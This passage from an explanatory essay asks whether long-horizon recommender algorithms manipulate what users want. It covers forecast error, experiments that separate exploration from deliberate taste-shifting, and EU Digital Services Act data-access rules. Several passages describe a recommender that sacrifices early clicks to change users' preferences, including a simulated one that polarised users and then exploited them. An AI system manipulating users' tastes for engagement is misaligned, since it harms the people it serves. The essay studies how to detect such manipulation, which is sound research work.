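After a week, the forecasts differ by half a percentage point. After half a year, they range from no change at all to a viewer who picks knife videos most of the time. The simulator adds no uncertainty of its own here. It multiplies the uncertainty that was already in the experiment. If the estimated weekly growth is too high by a fraction $\varepsilon$, then after $t$ weeks the forecast is too high by a factor of

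$$(1+\varepsilon)^t.$$

If a forecast assumes growth of 10% a week when the true rate is 5%, it will be only 4.8% too high after the first week, but more than three times the true value by week 26. An error in the puppets' estimate of 1.5 would compound in the same way.

Errors don't always grow like this. If tastes return to a baseline quickly enough, the forecasts will settle, and a mistake in $k$ will change where they settle rather than making them diverge. But then the experiment also has to measure how quickly tastes return, which a week-long experiment can't do.

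The example also uses the same $k$ for everyone. In the comics experiment, daily and less frequent readers responded to repetition in opposite ways, so an average response may describe neither group. Someone in their 21st week of watching knife videos may also respond differently from someone who has just joined an experiment.

A sensible check would be to fit the simulator to the first few weeks of a long experiment and have it predict the later ones. If a simulator fitted to seven weeks of data can't predict what people choose from the fixed slate in week 14, its predictions for next year aren't useful. The researchers should also run the simulator over the whole range of plausible values, as in the table, because the middle column alone makes the results look much more certain than they are.

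### Losing clicks now to gain more later

An accurate forecast of a viewer's tastes wouldn't explain why the policy changes them. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted attitudes, but the shift in attitudes may not have contributed to the increase in engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the experiments above don't measure it either.

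In the most direct test, a platform would train a myopic version and a long-horizon version of one recommender on the same data, with the same videos and the same measure of engagement, and assign users to them at random. If users' choices from a fixed slate shifted more under the long-horizon version, planning ahead would be contributing to the change. The published live tests of long-horizon recommenders described earlier don't show whether this happens, because they reported engagement, not tastes.

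It would be more telling if the long-horizon version got less engagement at first and more later, like the simulated recommender that first polarised its users and then exploited the result. Unwelcome content can also reduce how long real people watch. In the gun-control experiment by Liu and colleagues, moderates who started with a conservative video and then got the slanted mix watched for 4.9 minutes less than those who got the balanced mix. This loss would make sense only for a policy that predicts a larger gain later.

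Ordinary exploration produces the same pattern, however. A recommender that doesn't know a new user well has to try out unfamiliar topics. Many of them fail, so it gets fewer clicks for a while, then more once it has found what she likes. Suppose that the two versions get these results (again invented):

| Version | Clicks per week, weeks 1–4 | Clicks per week, weeks 5–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
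| Myopic | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Long-horizon | 90 | 110 | 1,240 |

We can't tell from engagement figures alone whether the long-horizon version changed what its users wanted during the first month or learned what they already wanted.

The long-horizon group's extra clicks could come from exploration, which improves the recommender's records, or from manipulation, which changes the users. To find out which, the platform could move everyone in week 13 to a fresh recommender that has no records of either group, and show both groups the same slates. If the extra clicks disappear, the earlier advantage probably came from better information. If the long-horizon group's users still click more on the items that version had promoted, they have changed.

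That still wouldn't settle the matter, because trying out topics on people can change what they like as a side effect. A second check would run the comparison on users whose tastes the recommender can already predict well from years of recent data, so exploration has less to add. If the recommender still loses clicks early on and recovers them only as these users' choices from the fixed slate change, manipulation becomes the better explanation. The platform could also retrain the recommender so that it gets no credit for changed tastes, as Farquhar and colleagues propose, then see whether the early losses disappear. But that requires a trustworthy model of how tastes change, which nobody has.

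These tests are inferred from how the algorithms work, and no published study appears to have run them on a live platform. They can also miss manipulation, because a policy may be able to change someone's tastes without losing any clicks, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues.

### What access the tests need

Outsiders can do some of this without a platform's help. The reranking experiment changed people's feeds on X, and Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X already offered. But nobody outside TikTok can train a myopic copy of TikTok's recommender and assign users to it. Morosini and colleagues point out that platform-run experiments give the strongest causal evidence but are rare and depend on the company's willingness. The full test would require randomly assigning people to versions of the recommender, recording everything each person was shown, knowing the horizon used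 in training, and repeatedly measuring the same people's tastes.

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides part of this for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from the design of their recommenders. The listed risks include harm to elections and civic debate, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, but not changes in what people want. A researcher could probably connect a growing taste for gambling to well-being, but would struggle to make the same connection for a growing interest in kitchen knives.

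Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable measures against the risks they find, and gives testing and adapting recommenders as an example. It doesn't require any particular test, so a platform can comply without comparing a myopic version of its recommender with a long-horizon one.

Article 40 covers access to data, and gives different rights to different people:

- Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. This could reveal how far ahead it is trained to look.
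- Vetted researchers can request non-public data for research on systemic risks or on measures against them. They apply through the regulator in the country where the platform is established, and must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data.
- Other researchers who meet some of the same conditions can get data that is already public on the platform. This includes posts and like counts, but not what any particular person was shown.

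The second route is the most useful here. The European Commission's detailed rules for it took effect on 29 October 2025, and their recitals list individual users' exposure histories and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers can request. If a platform has already compared recommenders with different horizons, its results could show whether the long-horizon version lost engagement early and gained it later. A platform can ask for changes to a request if the data would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative.

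Article 40 doesn't oblige a platform to run a new experiment for researchers or to ask its users anything. To measure people's tastes, researchers would have to recruit participants themselves and get their consent to link their answers to the platform's records. As of October 2026, the vetted route had been open for less than a year, so nobody could yet have used it to get access and then follow people for twelve months.

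The Commission has begun by enforcing the simpler right, access to public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers that access.

Article 38 may help sooner. It requires the same large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to use either that version or the profiled one for a year, and give everyone the same mixed slate at the start and the end.
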